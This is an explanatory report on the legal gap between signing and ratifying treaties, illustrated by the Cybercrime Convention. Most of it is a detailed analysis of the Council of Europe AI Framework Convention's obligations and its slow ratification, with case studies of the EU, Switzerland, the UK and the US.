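# The gap between signing and ratifying international commitments on AI

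## What does a state commit to when it signs a treaty, and what does ratification add?

States make international commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) through treaties, which create legal obligations, and political declarations, which do not. A state normally joins a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs the text to endorse it, and the state later accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it. Ratification can come years after signing, and some states never ratify. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states separate from the European Union (EU), opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. In late October 2026 its records listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, and the convention was not yet in force.

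How much this gap matters depends on what a signature alone obliges a state to do. In most cases that is very little.

### One treaty from adoption to entry into force

The Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, an older Council of Europe treaty, went through every stage and is well documented. It requires its parties to make hacking and other computer crimes offences in their own law, and to help one another obtain electronic evidence. The Council's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 8 November 2001, which settled the wording but bound no state. The convention opened for signature in Budapest fifteen days later. The United States, which had helped negotiate it as an observer, signed that day, but President George W. Bush did not send it to the Senate for another two years, according to the papers in the U.S. Senate's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2003).

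The Senate held a hearing on the convention in 2004, its foreign relations committee approved it in 2005, and the full chamber voted on 3 August 2006 to allow the president to ratify it. *Cybercrime*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, describes the Senate as having "ratified" the convention with that vote, a common usage that is wrong in international law. Bush signed the instrument of ratification, the formal document that declares a state's consent, on 22 September. The United States joined the convention only when its officials handed over that document in Strasbourg a week later, according to a government press release reposted by beSpacific (2006), a law and technology blog.

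| Date | Step | International legal effect for the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 8 November 2001 | Committee of Ministers adopts the text | None |
| 23 November 2001 | Convention opens for signature; US signs | A duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
| 17 November 2003 | President sends the convention to the Senate | No change |
| 3 August 2006 | Senate approves | No change |
| 22 September 2006 | President signs the instrument of ratification | No change |
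| 29 September 2006 | US deposits the instrument in Strasbourg | Consent to be bound |
| 1 January 2007 | Convention enters into force for the US | Full obligations as a party |

The convention had been in force since 1 July 2004. It needed five ratifications, and Lithuania supplied the fifth in March of that year, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime*. The AI convention's threshold is also five. A treaty therefore has its own date of entry into force, and a separate date for each state that joins later.

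A state that did not sign a treaty can still join by accession, which has the same effect as ratification but takes a single step. New Zealand acceded to the cybercrime convention on 28 August 2025, and the convention took effect there on 1 December. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2025) lists 81 parties as of that November, and two signatories that had not ratified. These are Ireland and South Africa, which the Council of Europe's *Parties to the Convention on Cybercrime* lists as observers. South Africa signed on the day the convention opened for signature in 2001, and Ireland signed three months later.

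### The rules on consent

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules for these stages. It opened for signature in May 1969 but did not enter into force until January 1980. It applies to treaties between states, and it still governs the states' relations with each other when an organisation such as the EU also takes part in a treaty.

Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lists the ways a state can express its consent to be bound: signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession, or any other means the states agree on. Under Article 12, a signature is enough to bind a state if the treaty gives it that effect, if the negotiating states agreed that it should, or if the signing state made that intention clear during the negotiation or in its representative's written authority to sign.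 Article 13 has a similar rule for treaties that two governments conclude by exchanging letters. Binding signature is common in treaties between two states and rare in treaties among many, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a guide for governments by the office that looks after more than 550 multilateral treaties.

States usually join a multilateral treaty by signing and then ratifying it, a procedure covered by Article 14 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Ratification is sometimes called acceptance or approval, with the same legal effect. Article 15 permits accession where the treaty or the states concerned allow it. Under Article 16, unless the treaty has a different rule, a state consents to be bound when it exchanges its instrument with the other states, deposits it with the depositary (the body that keeps the treaty and its records), or notifies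 them of it where they have agreed to that method.

The Vienna Convention defines ratification as an act "on the international plane", and its articles on ratification do not mention a parliamentary vote. The United Nations handbook warns governments that ratifying a treaty under their own constitution is not enough until they deposit the instrument of ratification. People still confuse the domestic and international acts because many countries use the same word for both. The difference can matter in practice because a government may win its vote and then delay the deposit or change its mind, and other states cannot hold it to the treaty until it deposits the instrument.

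A state can also consent to less than the whole text. Article 17 allows consent to part of a treaty only where the treaty permits it or the other consenting states agree. More often a state makes a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the legal effect of particular provisions for that state alone. Article 19 rules out reservations that the treaty prohibits or that are incompatible with its object and purpose. The United States attached six reservations to the cybercrime convention. One of them, according to the text on file at WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reserves the right to punish damage to data only where it causes serious harm. The State Department told the Senate that, with these reservations and some accompanying declarations, existing federal law would be enough to meet the convention's requirements. By narrowing a state's commitment, reservations can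 thus remove one cause of delay, the need to pass new legislation.

Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force on the terms it sets. If it sets none, every negotiating state must first consent to be bound. Because this would give each state a veto, most multilateral treaties set a threshold for entry into force. The clauses on signature, ratification and the depositary's functions apply from the day the treaty is adopted, because they have to operate before the rest. Article 25 allows states to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. A state can normally end provisional application by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

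Once a treaty is in force for a state that has ratified it, the state is bound by rules that do not apply to a signatory that has not ratified. Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, it must perform the treaty in good faith, and under Article 27 it may not use its own law to justify failing to do so. It can leave only under the treaty's withdrawal rules or on the limited grounds in general treaty law.

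### The duty between signature and ratification

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it ratifies or makes clear that it will not become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, so long as entry into force "is not unduly delayed".

Suppose two states sign a treaty, subject to ratification, under which one will return a captured archive to the other. If the holder burns the archive a month later, it breaches Article 18, because nothing is left to return. If it keeps the archive for ten years and never ratifies, it does not breach Article 18, because the duty to return the archive comes from the treaty, which does not yet bind it. The United Nations handbook likewise explains that a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive obligations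 under the treaty.

The duty constrains signatories most when a treaty concerns a particular thing that they could destroy, use up or give away, and much less when the treaty mainly requires states to pass laws. Signing the cybercrime convention did not oblige Ireland to create any computer offences or to staff the round-the-clock contact point that the convention requires of parties. It is hard to name an act by which Ireland alone could have defeated the convention's purpose, and inaction would almost never do so. The AI convention works largely through measures that each party takes at home, so it is probably closer to the cybercrime convention than to the archive.

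The scope of the duty is uncertain. The law professor Bradley (2002), in *U.S. Announces Intent Not to Ratify International Criminal Court Treaty*, points out that the Vienna Convention does not define "object and purpose" and that it is unclear how long the duty lasts. One could argue that a long enough silence shows a clear intention not to join, although the United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, forty years after signing it. It is also unclear whether Article 18 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states whether or not they have joined a given treaty. This matters for the United States, which has not ratified the Vienna Convention, though its officials have often accepted much of it as custom.

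The best-known use of this way out, and the one Bradley was writing about, involved the Rome Statute, which was adopted in July 1998 and set up the International Criminal Court. The United States signed it on 31 December 2000 under President Bill Clinton, who called it significantly flawed and advised his successor not to send it to the Senate until the flaws were fixed. On 6 May 2002 the Bush administration wrote to the UN Secretary-General, the statute's depositary. In the letter, which the State Department published as Bolton (2002), *International Criminal Court*, Under Secretary John Bolton said that the United States did not intend to become a party and "accordingly" had no legal obligations arising from its signature. He asked the depositary to show this intention in the status lists, but did not ask for the signature to be removed. According to UN News' *US says it will not become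 party to Rome Statute of International Criminal Court* (2002), the Secretary-General's spokesman said that he would circulate the notice to the states concerned, "consistent with normal practice".

Bradley judged the letter consistent with international law, because no rule obliges a signatory to ratify and Article 18 allows for such a declaration. The practical effects Bradley identified were modest. If the United States later refused the court's requests for help, nobody could argue that the refusal breached the interim duty, and no party to the statute could argue that by signing the United States had waived its objection to trials of its citizens. The letter could not end the court's jurisdiction over Americans who commit crimes on the territory of a party, because that jurisdiction rests on the other country's consent.

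Ending the duty took one letter, with no vote or notice period, which is a fair indication that the duty is weak. However, a government that sends such a letter faces diplomatic consequences that it would avoid by simply taking no further action on the treaty.

### Three domestic procedures

Multilateral treaties leave time between signature and ratification so that governments can obtain approval at home and change their laws. There is generally no deadline for ratification. The approval process varies considerably between countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which all signed the cybercrime convention on the same day.

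In the United States, the president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The Congressional Research Service (2015) explains that an executive agreement does not need this consent and that Congress can authorise one by legislation. The choice of form can therefore decide whether a minority of senators can block an agreement. This distinction between treaties and executive agreements is a matter of American law. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention covers written agreements between states "whatever [their] particular designation", so an executive agreement that creates legal obligations binds the country internationally just as a Senate-approved treaty does.

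British governments can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote in its favour. Under the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a minister must publish the treaty and lay it before Parliament, and may ratify it if 21 sitting days pass without either House resolving against it. The Act put the Ponsonby Rule, a practice dating from 1924, into statute. If the Lords object, the government can still ratify after explaining why. If the Commons object, the explanation starts another 21-day period, according to *Treaty*, a UK Parliament guide to its procedures.

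In Switzerland, voters as well as parliament can block ratification. The Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, signs and ratifies treaties, but it needs parliament's approval before ratifying any except minor or delegated ones. This approval authorises ratification but does not require it, according to *Practice Guide to International Treaties* (Schenker, 2023), a manual for the Swiss foreign ministry. Citizens or cantons can then force a referendum on certain treaties, including those that contain important legislative provisions or need new federal laws, if 50,000 citizens or eight cantons request one within 100 days. Joining a supranational community or a collective security organisation always requires a referendum, with a majority of both voters and cantons in favour. If the voters reject a treaty, the government cannot ratify it and must stop any provisional application.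 If no obstacle remains, the government normally ratifies within a year.

A country's formal procedure determines who can stop a treaty, but it is a poor guide to how long ratification will take. The United States has the most demanding parliamentary requirement of the three countries, yet it ratified the cybercrime convention first, after four years and ten months. Almost two years of that passed before the Senate received the text. Britain took nine and a half years and Switzerland nearly ten, delays far too long to be explained by Britain's 21 sitting days or Switzerland's 100-day referendum window.

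### Treaties and political declarations

These procedures do not apply to political declarations, which states endorse without creating legal obligations. They need no ratification, so there is no gap between signing and ratifying them. A state that ignores a declaration may face criticism, but it does not incur international legal responsibility.

A document's title is a weak guide to whether it is a treaty or a political text. Schenker (2015), in *Practice Guide to International Treaties*, an earlier edition of the Swiss manual, ranks the evidence, starting with the wording. "Shall" and "undertakes" belong in treaties, while "intends" and "wishes" belong in political texts. Next come the nature of the content, any clause that expressly denies legal effect, and the final clauses on entry into force and withdrawal that only treaties need. The title comes last, partly because some governments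 use "memorandum of understanding" for agreements they mean to be binding, often to suit their domestic procedures. The Swiss Federal Council can conclude a non-binding text without parliamentary approval, though it must keep the foreign affairs committees informed and consult them on major plans.

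## What does the Council of Europe AI convention require, and who has ratified it?

The Council of Europe's AI convention is clearly a treaty by the tests in the Swiss manual, because its main articles use "shall" and it ends with clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. It is formally a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the Council of Europe (2024) published it as number 225 in its treaty series. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

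The treaty is a framework convention, so it sets general principles and leaves much of the detail to each party and to later agreements. The Council of Europe (2024) issued an explanatory report with the text, as a guide to its meaning but not an authoritative interpretation. According to this report, each party agrees to apply its existing human rights obligations to AI systems, from their design to their retirement, and the drafters did not intend to create new human rights.

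Most of the convention's articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can count. Under the explanatory report, administrative measures, non-binding guidance and court decisions can also count. Article 1 lets parties scale their measures to the severity and probability of harm. A government with strong data protection and equality laws could therefore ratify the convention and change little, while another might reasonably conclude that it needs a new AI statute.

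### Duties that cover public authorities

Articles 4 and 5 contain two general duties, to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and to protect democratic institutions and processes from it. Seven principles follow: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Their wording varies in strength. Parties must ensure that people have effective privacy guarantees, but they need only promote reliability "as appropriate", and for safe innovation they are only called on to allow supervised testing environments.

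The articles on risk and remedies are more concrete. Suppose a party's welfare agency uses an AI system to decide who receives a benefit. The convention applies because the agency is a public authority, and it would still apply if the agency paid a company to run the system. Under Article 16, the party must have measures to identify, reduce and monitor the risks to claimants' rights, and to keep records. Where appropriate, these measures must include testing the system before its first use and after any significant change.

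A claimant rejected by the system has rights under Articles 14 and 15. The party must ensure that someone documents how the system works and is used, that the claimant can get enough of this information to contest the decision, and that there is an authority to complain to. It must also provide procedural safeguards, which according to the explanatory report include human review before or after the decision. If claimants deal with a chatbot on the agency's website, the agency should normally tell them that they are not talking to a person.

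These remedies apply only to AI systems that "significantly affect" human rights and to decisions that a system made or "substantially informed", and each party has discretion over what those phrases mean. Parties also have discretion over bans. The convention itself prohibits no use of AI, but Article 16 requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two parties might both comply even if one bans live facial recognition in public places and the other permits it.

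### Defence, national security and research

The convention excludes national defence entirely. The drafters took this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit.

The exclusion for national security is narrower. A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, whether a public body or a company carries them out. Those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, the convention still covers civilian uses of a system that also has security uses. It also covers ordinary police work, unless national security is at stake.

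The convention also excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company training a new model would normally be outside the convention until it made the model available. The system should in principle comply from then on, including in how the company designed and developed it, according to the explanatory report. Parties must also exchange useful information about risks that arise in research. Even so, the convention offers little protection against dangers that arise in a laboratory before release, or in a military programme at any stage.

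### The choice over private companies

A bank that uses AI to decide loan applications is acting on its own behalf, so the rules for the welfare agency do not automatically apply to it. Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to address the risks from private actors but lets it choose how. A party can apply the convention's principles and obligations to them directly or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.

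Both options are legally binding, but the second can require little in practice. Under the explanatory report, a party that chooses it need not pass new laws and may rely on voluntary measures, though the drafters expected such parties to develop their approaches over time. The legal scholar Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the treaty's treatment of public and private actors to the context in which states negotiated it.

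Three signatories had declared their choice by late October 2026:

- Norway declared when it signed that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors.
- Ukraine, also at signature, chose other appropriate measures. It added that the convention would not apply to territory under Russian occupation until Ukraine regained full control of it.
- The EU declared when it ratified that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act, the 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI systems in the EU.

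The other 18 can wait until they ratify. The number of ratifications will therefore be a poor measure of how far the convention applies to private companies, which build most AI systems. Norway has promised to hold companies to the convention's principles, while Ukraine could meet its duty with a voluntary scheme.

Apart from this choice, a state has few ways to narrow what it accepts. Article 34 permits only one reservation, for federal states whose central government cannot impose the convention's obligations on their regions. This could help the United States, Canada and Switzerland. However, the United States could not use reservations to avoid changing federal law, which is how it used them for the cybercrime convention. It may have less need for such reservations here, because the AI convention's obligations are fairly loose.

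### How the parties would follow up

Once the convention is in force, representatives of the parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties. They can discuss problems, consider amendments, recommend interpretations and help to settle disputes, but their recommendations will not be binding. The convention's text sets no timetable for meetings. The Council of Europe's Secretary General will call one whenever necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers requests one.

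Each party must report to the conference on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors, first within two years of becoming a party and periodically after that. The conference decides what form the reports take. The drafters encouraged parties to invite signatories that have not ratified to share similar information, but those signatories have no duty to do so.

Most of the checking will happen within each country. Article 26 requires each party to set up or designate at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. This could be an existing data protection authority or equality body. The explanatory report also allows for oversight units inside government bodies that supervise AI, provided they are sufficiently distant from those they oversee, though this is a weaker guarantee than a separate regulator would offer.

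The convention has no court of its own and, unlike some arms treaties, no international inspectors. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

### Signatures, ratifications and the threshold

The table shows the convention's status on 23 October 2026, according to the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch Treaty Database, a government register of treaties and their parties.

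| Date of signature | Council of Europe member states | Other signatories | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States | EU, 15 May 2026 |
| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro | – | None |
| 11 February 2025 | – | Canada, Japan | None |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein | – | None |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland | – | None |
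| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine | – | None |
| 2 September 2025 | – | Uruguay | None |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina | – | None |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia | – | None |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia | – | None |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania | – | None |

Albania's signature brought the total to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's change log shows that new entries have appeared between four days and a month after the event, so a ratification in October might not have appeared there yet. As of early December, however, no government appears to have announced one.

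Other accounts of the convention's status are less reliable. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), a post for the company BABL AI, was updated in August 2025 to say that the convention would enter into force on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France, Norway and others. Nobody had ratified it by then, and France has not even signed it. Official documents contain smaller errors. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists Montenegro among the states that signed on the opening day, although it signed two months later.

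Under Article 30, the convention needs the consent of five signatories to enter into force, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel all ratified, the total would reach five, but the convention would still not enter into force because none of them is a member state.

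Once the threshold is met, the convention takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period ends. If the four missing ratifications all came by the end of December 2026, it would enter into force on 1 April 2027, almost two years and seven months after it opened for signature. If the last came in January, it would enter into force on 1 May. Even with an April 2027 start, the parties would have until April 2028 to agree rules of procedure for their conference, and the first national reports would not be due until April 2029.

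The delay also prevents some countries from joining. Besides the Council of Europe's members and the EU, only the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiations may sign. Five have signed, but Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. Countries that took no part, such as Brazil and India, can accede only once the convention is in force, and then only if every party agrees to invite them.

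### The EU's 20 months

On 28 August 2024, the Council of the European Union authorised the EU to sign the convention, through its *Council Decision on the signing, on behalf of the European Union* (2024). This Council consists of ministers from the EU's member states and is a different body from the Council of Europe. The EU signed on 5 September, subject to "conclusion", its term for deciding to be bound by a treaty.

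The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that decision nine months later, on 3 June 2025. The Council could adopt it by qualified majority but first needed the European Parliament's consent, because the convention covers a field in which the two legislate together. Parliament's committees on the internal market and on civil liberties recommended consent in late January 2026, as Szczepanski (2026) reported in *Council of Europe AI Convention*. The full Parliament consented on 11 March by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

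The Council adopted its decision on 21 April. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May at a meeting of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, according to a Council of Europe notice (2026).

The EU ratified the convention 20 months after signing it. About 18 of those months were split almost equally between waiting for the Commission's proposal and waiting for Parliament to vote on it, and the other two followed the vote. The EU spent none of this time writing a law to implement the convention, because the AI Act had entered into force five weeks before the EU signed. The Commission argued that the Act already covered the convention's principles and obligations to a large extent. A signatory that still has to legislate could easily need longer than the EU, which had its main law in place and a comfortable majority in Parliament.

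Ratification changed little within the EU. The AI Act applies whether or not the convention is in force, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the EU will implement the convention exclusively through that Act and other EU law. The declaration on companies commits the EU to the convention's principles but names the Act as the means of applying them, so it is unclear what would follow if the EU later weakened the Act.

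### Why EU member states have not signed

None of the EU's 27 member states has signed the convention, although all of them belong to the Council of Europe and Article 30 opens the convention to every member. Article 27 also sets out how any parties that belong to the EU should apply EU rules among themselves.

Under the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, only the EU may conclude an international agreement that could affect its common rules or alter their scope. The Council of the European Union reasoned that this rule applies to the convention because it overlaps so much with the AI Act, and that "only the Union should become a party". The absence of France and Germany from the table is therefore not a sign that either opposes the convention.

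This makes the threshold harder to reach. The three ratifications required from member states could otherwise have come from any of the Council of Europe's 46 members, but for now they must come from the 19 outside the EU. Fifteen of those have signed, and Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. The EU's ratification counts as only one ratification, although it brings in a market of 27 countries.

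EU member states might still join later if the EU does not get the votes it wants in the conference of the parties. The convention does not specify how many votes each party has, and the EU wants 27, one for each of its members. With the minimum of five parties, and one vote for each of the others, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. The parties must agree the rules of procedure by consensus, so any of them could refuse. If that happens, the Council of the European Union wants the Commission to propose that member states join alongside the EU. In its *Statement by the Commission* (2024), the European Commission undertook only to "consider other appropriate courses of action". The parties will not have to settle the rules until after the convention enters into force, so this route is unlikely to supply any of the ratifications needed for that to happen.

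## What is holding up the other signatories of the AI convention?

When the convention opened for signature in September 2024, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. By late October 2026, only one of the 21 signatories had ratified: the EU, which took 20 months. Some of the others have had little time, as four of the 15 Council of Europe member states that signed did so in the previous twelve months. But eight of the other member states had already waited longer than the EU did.

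Switzerland is changing its laws before it ratifies. The British government speaks well of the convention but will not say when it will ratify, and the Trump administration opposes international control of AI in general. There is less evidence on the other signatories, and the cause of the delay is unclear for several of them.

### Switzerland's slipping timetable

Switzerland has explained its plans in more detail than the UK or the United States. The Federal Council ordered a review of possible AI rules in November 2023. On 12 February 2025 it decided to ratify the convention and incorporate it into Swiss law, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Switzerland signed the convention six weeks later.

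The legal part of the review, also published by the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, found that Swiss law already applies fully to AI. Ratifying the convention would still require some amendments, while moving closer to the EU's AI Act would take far-reaching legislation. The Federal Council chose to pursue ratification. It plans general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection, and will otherwise amend the laws of particular sectors.

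The Swiss government said it would put a draft law out for consultation by the end of 2026. The Federal Chancellery's *Artificial intelligence*, a web page on the government's AI work, still gave that date in June. On 28 October the Federal Office of Communications announced that the consultation would take place in spring 2027, and Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* gave the same date that day. The Office's announcement gives no reason for the change.

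A delay of a few months matters little on its own, but this one came before the public had seen a draft. By spring 2027, more than two years will have passed since the decision to ratify.

The draft will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Some of the work behind it appears in *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), a set of factsheets that the Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) wrote for a workshop in October 2025. The factsheets cover nine topics, from automated decisions to technical standards, and the first shows why Switzerland cannot rely on its existing law alone.

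Swiss data protection law already requires a company that uses AI to screen job applicants to assess the risks beforehand if its use of personal data puts applicants' rights at high risk. But that assessment mainly concerns privacy and does not directly cover discrimination by a private employer. The law also requires no assessment for a system that uses no personal data.

Enforcement is also fairly weak. A company that skips the assessment faces no direct penalty, although the data protection commissioner can order the company to do it and threaten a fine of up to 250,000 francs. Companies rarely consult the commissioner about high risks, because they can consult their own data protection adviser instead. The Bundesamt für Justiz concluded that these assessments alone would not meet the convention's requirements. Its officials now have to design a broader assessment that is precise enough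 to prevent harm without making companies do the same work twice.

Switzerland must also consider whether to ban any uses of AI. Its constitution already prohibits public bodies from restricting fundamental rights without a legal basis or violating the core of those rights. Banning specific uses of AI by public bodies would therefore be largely symbolic, according to the factsheets, unless the ban were written into the constitution. These constitutional limits do not apply to companies, so barring them from emotion recognition or social scoring, for example, would require new legislation. The Federal Council has told parliament that it is too early for specific bans, according to a summary in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*.

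The Swiss government has also yet to decide on supervision. It will consider both state supervision and models that combine industry self-regulation with government oversight, according to Mondaq's *Switzerland outlines regulatory approach to artificial intelligence*. The convention requires at least one independent oversight body, so self-regulation alone would probably not be enough.

Several steps remain before Switzerland can ratify:

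1. The government holds the consultation, which normally lasts at least three months.
2. The Federal Council revises the draft and sends it to parliament, along with a request to approve the convention.
3. Both chambers of parliament debate and vote on them.
4. The Federal Council can ratify once the referendum period has passed or the voters have approved.

When Switzerland last overhauled its data protection law, it began the consultation in December 2016 and parliament passed the law in September 2020. At the same pace, parliament would pass the AI law around the start of 2031. A referendum could add a couple of years, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland in no rush to tame artificial intelligence*. The AI law may well be shorter and easier to agree on, but Swiss ratification before 2029 still looks unlikely.

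In the meantime the Swiss government is promoting voluntary measures. Legislation usually takes several years, so it makes sense to start with measures that can begin sooner, according to *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), a government press release about a meeting with business, academia and civil society. In October the Federal Office of Communications published a survey of AI measures across the federal government and a guide for companies and trade associations writing their own codes of conduct. Such codes could count towards the convention's requirements for private companies, because Switzerland can choose to meet those requirements through "other appropriate measures". The codes would not close the gaps in the law on public authorities.

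The ministers in charge are not enthusiastic about international regulation. Albert Rösti, whose ministry is helping to draft the law, said in July 2026 that international governance of AI was welcome if it was "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Switzerland could take this position and still ratify such a flexible convention, but it suggests that the country will do little more than the convention requires.

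Opinion outside government is divided. A spokesperson for the business association digitalswitzerland told Swissinfo that the plan struck the right balance between regulation and innovation. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch called it "timid", though a step in the right direction. Angela Müller, who runs the group's Zurich office, was harsher in a June 2026 interview by Heimann, *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, whose headline quotes her as attributing Switzerland's slow progress on AI regulation to intensive lobbying. Lobbying could well explain why the plan is so modest. It is harder to show that lobbying caused the latest delay, since one would expect three ministries drafting a law on nine difficult topics to be slow anyway.

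### The UK's unanswered question

The British government has been asked when it will ratify the convention and has not answered. In the House of Lords on 3 February 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify it and how the government planned to implement it. He reminded ministers that one of them had praised the convention the week before as a clear international baseline grounded in shared values. Lord Leong, answering for the government, listed the international bodies the UK works with, including the Council of Europe, but did not mention ratification, according to Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026).

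A peer raised the question again on 23 June, pointing out that the UK had signed almost two years earlier. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the minister called the convention "flexible" and said that it created no new human rights obligations and gave states broad discretion over how to implement it. The minister gave no date and did not say that the UK intended to ratify.

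A written answer in between, on 9 March, gave a little more detail. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government whip, said that the UK would implement the convention in a "proportionate, innovation-friendly way", using existing human rights law and sector regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2026). This suggests that the government still plans to join, but she committed only to implementing the convention, and the UK could follow its principles at home without ratifying it.

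None of these answers explained the delay, but they make it less convincing that the UK needs to change its laws first. If existing law and regulators are enough, a minister could lay the convention before Parliament now and ratify it after 21 sitting days, unless either House objected.

The UK might still have some legal changes to make before it ratifies. The peer who asked the June question quoted an earlier government statement that "existing laws and measures will be enhanced" once the UK ratified, and British governments normally make any necessary legal changes before ratifying a treaty. But ministers have not named any law that has to change, and in more recent answers they have emphasised how little the convention requires.

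The British government's plans for a domestic AI bill could complicate ratification. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would legislate on companies developing the most powerful AI models. No such law has followed, and Leong said in February only that the government would legislate "where necessary". *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who has proposed a set of international principles called the Manchester Compact, has since indicated that international principles should come before a British bill.

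Ratification does not have to wait for that bill. The convention's firmest rules concern cases such as a council's software wrongly refusing someone a benefit, and a law about the developers of the most powerful models would do little for that person. The government might still prefer to settle its whole approach to AI at once. Ratification would then have to wait for the bill, which would itself have to wait for a new international agreement.

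The most likely explanation is that ratification is a low priority. Ministers would get little credit for it, and each delay brings only an awkward question in the Lords. The position could therefore change quickly, since a minister who wanted to ratify would face fewer obstacles than the Swiss government does.

### The United States: opposition and an easier route

The United States signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, under President Joe Biden, who left office four and a half months later. Neither Biden nor President Donald Trump appears to have sent it to the Senate.

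The Trump administration's position on international AI governance makes US ratification unlikely. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control and govern AI centrally. In the June debate in the House of Lords, a peer said the Americans would rather lead the world in AI than regulate it internationally. Neither remark was about the convention, which creates no central regulator and leaves enforcement to each party. But an administration with this view has little reason to spend time persuading two-thirds of the Senate to approve a human rights treaty on AI.

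The United States has not formally renounced its signature, as far as the treaty record shows. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database listed nothing from it like the 2002 letter renouncing its signature of the International Criminal Court's statute. It therefore still has the weak interim obligation of any signatory.

A president who wanted to join could probably avoid the Senate by using an executive agreement. International law would allow this, because the convention lets states join by "acceptance" as well as by ratification. The Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury pollution, this way in November 2013. It did so without a Senate vote on the basis that existing American law was enough to carry out the treaty.

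An administration could make a similar case for the AI convention. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test high-impact AI systems before using them, assess their effects and give people a way to appeal. These requirements cover much of what the convention requires of public authorities. For companies, the United States could choose the convention's option of "other appropriate measures", and the one reservation the convention permits would help with matters that belong to the states.

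One weakness in the argument is that an executive agreement of this kind cannot change federal law, so it would work only if existing law met every obligation. A later administration could also withdraw the budget office's rules, which are administrative policy, while the treaty stayed in force. Senators might object to losing their vote, especially since President George W. Bush sent them the cybercrime convention even though the State Department thought existing law would be enough.

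The main obstacle in the United States is political opposition. The Senate's two-thirds rule would matter only under a president who wanted to ratify the convention. Even then, American ratification would not count towards the three required from Council of Europe member states.

### Which European countries could supply the three ratifications?

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein share a reason to wait. They belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), through which they adopt most of the EU's single market law without being EU members. The EU marked the AI Act as relevant to the EEA, so the three countries can expect to apply it once they and the EU agree to add it to the EEA's rules. In June 2025 the Norwegian government published a draft law to apply the Act in Norway.

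The three countries would be sensible to put the Act in place first, because they could then use it to meet most of the convention's requirements, as the EU does. Norway has the most to gain from this order because it has promised to apply the convention's principles to private companies, which a voluntary scheme would be unlikely to achieve. This explanation is an inference from the countries' legal position, and it is unclear whether their governments are waiting for the Act. If they are, all three could be ready to ratify at about the same time, and their ratifications alone would meet the convention's member-state requirement.

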